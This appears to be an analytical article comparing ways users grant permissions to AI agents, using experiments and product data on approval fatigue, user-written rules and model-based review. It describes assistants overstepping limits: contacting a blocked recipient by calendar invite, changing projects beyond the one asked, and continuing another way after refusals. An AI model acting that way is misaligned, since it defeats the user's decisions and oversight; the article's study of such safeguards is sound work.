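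The update also groups the sources of risk as manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Thezvi would have kept an older distinction between a model with the wrong goals and one that makes mistakes. That distinction is useful to people who grant standing permissions because the two problems need different fixes. If an assistant confuses the two Daniels, it has made a mistake that a stored address prevents. Correcting the address book won't help when an assistant finds Okoro's address blocked and sends him a calendar invitation to finish the job.

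Anthropic governs Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. When a user is away, rules let them identify afterward which one the model broke, while good judgment may cover cases that no rule mentions, such as the calendar invitation. Neither document gives the user a way to specify an approved recipient, such as Daniel Ortiz.

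### How often models ask when they should

A model may not always ask when a policy tells it to. In OpenAI's test, Operator asked in 92% of cases. If that rate applied independently to each of twelve Friday emails, the chance that Operator would send at least one without asking would be 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%.

The calculation is rough because the 92% is an average over many kinds of task. A model may always ask about emails and often fail to ask about other tasks, or the reverse. If the failures depended entirely on the task, a user would have a 92% chance of being asked all twelve times and an 8% chance of never being asked. The expected number of unapproved emails is just under one either way. But if the model never asked about emails, the user would find out after the first Friday and could switch to drafts for the other eleven.

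Operator's figure is also almost two years old, and the models behind dots are much newer. The more recent Auto-review results can't replace Operator's figure, because Auto-review doesn't decide when to ask a user about an email. In its December announcement, OpenAI says it has used testing to strengthen the checks that make a dot draft an email and wait for approval. The announcement gives no rate for this and refers readers to the dots system card for OpenAI's testing methods.

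Judging the December change would require two rates: how often a dot asks when it lacks permission, and how often it asks when it already has it. A model that always asked would score 100% on the first but be unusable, while one that never asked would score perfectly on the second but send whatever it had written to Daniel Ortiz or anyone else.

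## How people grant permissions in practice

Even if a dot always asked when it lacked permission, the outcome would depend on how carefully the user answered. Researchers have studied this by watching people approve single actions, having them write rules in advance, and counting clicks in real products. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and programming tools, so it applies only indirectly to a standing permission to send email.

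### Three ways to supervise the same day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the US who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day in August 2026. The assistant tidied the inbox, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, and the screen didn't label them as such.

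One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight go ahead and passing ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, participants in the third group wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and went ahead without a question.

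| | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for overreach that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

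The rules worked as intended, but participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on the spot. The other 15 went ahead under a "do it automatically" rule, while "never" rules stopped 31.

Part of the difference in approval rates could come from who was answering. People who had chosen "never" for private information received no requests about it, so those who did receive requests were probably more permissive. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because 19 of the 35 people in this group let the assistant read their private messages, including two whose rules let it read private data automatically, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved each action.

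Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because this group received fewer requests than the group that approved every action. People who write rules may assume that any request reaching them has already passed a check, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

The study does show that people sometimes approve a concrete request they had ruled out in advance. Before the task, participants answered questions about hypothetical actions, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional extra they hadn't requested. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received the matching request under an "ask me first" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Similarly, a user might be sure in December that Daniel Okoro should never see the Friday summary, but agree to share it with him in February when the assistant explains that he has asked about progress.

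The result measures whether people kept the assistant to its task, not whether they came to harm. One of the seven extra actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 people in the rules group who got this request approved it. Many of them may simply have liked the idea. They also had no real money or messages at stake. Yan added people to the rules group after the first round of recruitment, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the gap was slightly larger in the original sample.

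Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a product maker who relied on satisfaction surveys would not notice that one design allowed much more overreach.

### What the experiment leaves open about narrower limits

Yan's rules were about as broad as "may send email". The category of sending or publishing covered three actions the tasks required (replying to a dinner host, messaging a roommate and inviting a colleague) and two they didn't (calling the airport and posting publicly about the trip). "Do it automatically" would have allowed all five and "never" would have blocked them, so 31 of the 35 participants understandably chose "ask me first".

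A rule that named the host, the roommate and the colleague as the only recipients would have separated the two kinds without any questions. Permission to pay only the ride company would have blocked the purchases of travel insurance and a lounge pass. A spending cap would not have worked, because the necessary ride cost $35, more than either extra ($12 and $25).

The remaining three cases were deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. None of them involved sending anything, so preventing them would have required limits on what the assistant could delete or read. A time window would have stopped none of the seven cases, since they all happened on the day the assistant was supposed to be working. The study also can't show how people handle end dates or renewals, or whether they forget a permission after a month.

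This is only a calculation of what narrower rules could have done. No participant had the option of naming a recipient, and Yan leaves a test of more specific rules to future work. Broad categories also don't fully explain why people chose "ask me first". Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have had no downside for participants, yet 23 of the 35 wanted to decide case by case.

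They were writing rules without knowing what the assistant would do that day. The Friday summary is an easier case, because the user knows in December what the email is for, who should get it and roughly what it will contain. A study of recurring tasks might therefore find people more willing to decide in advance.

Narrow limits are also easier to enforce. Yan built a program that used a model to sort an assistant's tools into categories by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A rule that allows only the recipient daniel.ortiz@client.example doesn't require a model to sort tools into categories.

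### When people choose "always"

People are more willing to make lasting decisions about data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as a travel booking service. They could let it always share the data, share it this time but ask again, not share it this time but ask again, or never share it.

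The researchers tried to make participants cautious by first asking them about privacy and by warning them that the assistant might request data it didn't need, which it did in five of the 20 questions.

When the assistant requested only necessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always" at least once. The paper elsewhere gives 95.1% for one or more decisions and doesn't explain the difference. On average, people chose "always" for 33.8% of decisions and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers applied only to the current request. Answers varied a good deal by subject.

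| Area of life | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

People's choices also depended on which tool received the data. For work tasks, people chose "always" 43.8% of the time for a calendar, 27.7% for email and 22.6% for a cloud drive. For travel, the figure was 43.9% for a calendar but only 17.8% for a cloud drive, which in those scenarios held documents such as passport scans. A single switch for "work" or "travel" would therefore be too coarse for many people. Email was a single destination in the study, so the results don't show whether people would distinguish between one recipient and another.

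When the assistant also requested data it didn't need, the share of people who chose "always" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, and the share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. The fall in "always" may be partly an effect of the design, because five questions give people fewer chances to choose it than 15 do. Having fewer questions can't explain the rise in "never", so that rise is better evidence that mistakes make people more careful.

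When participants believed that a piece of unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. No participant made the right decision on every piece of data, and they shared too much far more often than too little. If an assistant says it needs the budget to write a status report, a user could easily share it even when the report doesn't require it.

### Predicting what a person would decide

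Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's decisions so that people wouldn't have to make each one. Their system combines a language model, which is given some of a person's earlier answers, with a method that finds other people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system was limited to its highest-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions.

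The test covered 7,563 decisions, 5,244 of which were to share, so a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no earlier answers from the person, the system was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9%. With answers to between one and four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The system would also have shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. The test included only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out the cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are probably the hardest to predict.

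An accuracy of 85% means about one mistake in seven, the same rate at which Android's reused answers went against users' wishes in the 2017 field study. That is too many if the system acts on its predictions, but may be good enough if it only fills in a form for the user to check. Predictions also work poorly for people whose answers vary. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, the system was right only 49.0% of the time.

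### What software practitioners report

Programmers have used assistants that request permission for longer than most people have. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because the data are self-reported. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests, and others mentioned deadlines.

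People's stated preferences are encouraging for bounded permissions. Most (81.3%) were more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 98.1% were more willing when the assistant could only read. More than half (56.1%) wanted finer controls over permissions or resources, and 57.9% wanted a lasting log of what the assistant had done. However, 58.9% said they would never give an assistant access to email or other personal information. But they mostly used these assistants for programming, which rarely requires access to email, so their answers don't show that people would refuse an assistant whose job is to send a weekly report.

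Several interviewees described assistants overreaching within the permissions they had been granted. One interviewee gave an assistant access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the assistant then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals.

Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that users should be able to refuse either one action or a whole approach. For example, "Don't contact Okoro about this project" would rule out a calendar invitation as well as an email.

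### What people approve in real use

Companies can count what users click but rarely know which clicks were mistakes. Users of the programming tool Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions in the same product. Plans give users more to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the whole task.

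Anthropic then tested attention directly by hiring a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some of the clearest evidence of approval fatigue among people using assistants, since the command was just as dangerous whenever it appeared.

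These testers did much worse than the volunteers in the preview study by Hossain and colleagues, perhaps because half of the actions in that study were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among dozens of routine ones. An ordinary user's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers. But the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people protecting their own mailbox.

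Users also reduce the number of permission requests themselves, usually with broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. According to Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules such as "anything that runs Python", which permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

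People tend to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder's report on it, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, users also interrupt the assistant more often, with the rate rising from about 5% of steps to 9%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step, while experienced users let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong.

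Some of this may be because people who are uncomfortable with the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions. The strategy also depends on people being able to step in, and it is too late for that once an email has gone out.

### The case for asking every time

These results feed a dispute over who should decide: the user each time, a reviewing model, or the user in advance through bounded permissions.

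Asking every time lets the user decide when they know the most. In the week of the dispute with Daniel's firm, for example, the user could hold the summary back. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action blocked the most overreach and took only about eight seconds per request. The preview study showed that better screens help too. Supporters can fairly argue that fatigue is a reason to stop asking about trivial actions, and that an assistant that asked only before contacting other people would keep its user's attention.

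The request for the Friday summary may be the fifty-first permission request of the day, after others about calendar entries, file names and other people's emails. By that point, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20. Asking also fails when the user can't respond, for example on a train. Participants in Yan's simulation who had to approve or reject each action let 40% of the overreach through, even though they had little time to get tired. Asking about fewer actions would help with fatigue, but someone would then have to decide which actions don't need approval, and that decision is itself a standing permission.

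### The case for a reviewing model

Anthropic's reviewing model, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and that rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 937. The model needs no set-up and works whether or not the user is available. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

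In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model did the grading and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the next week. Many people who use Claude for email or documents may therefore have a model deciding permissions for them without having chosen this.

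The strongest figures in favour of model review come from a company that sells it, and they concern programming. A reviewing model can recognise a command that wipes a database as dangerous from the command itself, but if it doesn't know about the price negotiation, it can't tell that an email to Daniel Okoro should be stopped.

The model is also weaker at judging consent than at spotting danger. It approved 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the risk but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For the Friday summary, it might treat "keep Daniel posted" as permission to write to Daniel's deputy. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action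 carefully, switching to the model is arguably a step backwards.

In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Claude Code, like OpenAI's Auto-review, blocks the action and lets the assistant look for a safer route. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids some careless approvals, but the new route may be a channel the user never considered.

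### The case for bounded permissions

With a bounded permission, the user makes the decision once, at a quiet moment, and fixed code applies it every week. The code would block an email to Okoro without any information about the negotiation. Practitioners say they are more comfortable with this kind of access. A bounded permission also uses the user's attention where it is probably best, if the difference between plans and single requests in Claude Code is a guide.

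The evidence mostly supports the objection that people won't fill in a recipient, a channel, a time window and a template for every small job. Yan's participants had four simple rules to write and left 81% of them at "ask me first", and many Claude Code users wrote rules that allowed almost anything. People who say they want finer controls may still not use them.

Narrow permission rules are inconvenient in programming because the commands keep changing, so a rule for one command saves only one permission request. A weekly report goes to the same address each time, so one narrow rule replaces twelve requests over twelve weeks. Rules for routine messages could therefore be both narrow and convenient, although they wouldn't help someone whose assistant writes to new people every day.

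For a request like "keep Daniel posted", the assistant can also draft the record, taking the end date from the tracker and the template from the user's last few reports. The user then has to check one plain sentence and an example email instead of filling in four settings. The prediction study suggests that such drafts would usually be close to what the user wants, even with little history.

Yan suggests that an assistant could also propose a rule when a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient. The rule would allow those messages, and the assistant would still ask about anyone new. Salerno and colleagues give a good reason for caution. Ten approvals in a row may show that the user is happy for Ortiz to get these emails, or only that the user was tired or in a hurry. The assistant can reasonably treat the approvals as a reason to ask whether the user wants the rule, but not as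 consent to it.

A user may accept a proposal as carelessly as any other request, and approving the Friday proposal without reading it allows twelve emails to one address. That still does less damage than clicking "Always allow" on a mail connector, which allows any email to anyone. This holds only if the program keeps the defaults narrow, because a model trained to avoid interruptions might propose allowing emails to the client's whole domain.

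None of these studies tested whether people notice when a proposed limit is wrong. Researchers could test this by having people set up a recurring email and planting one error in the proposal, such as Okoro's address or an end date a year too late. They could compare how many people corrected it with how many caught the same error in a weekly approval request.
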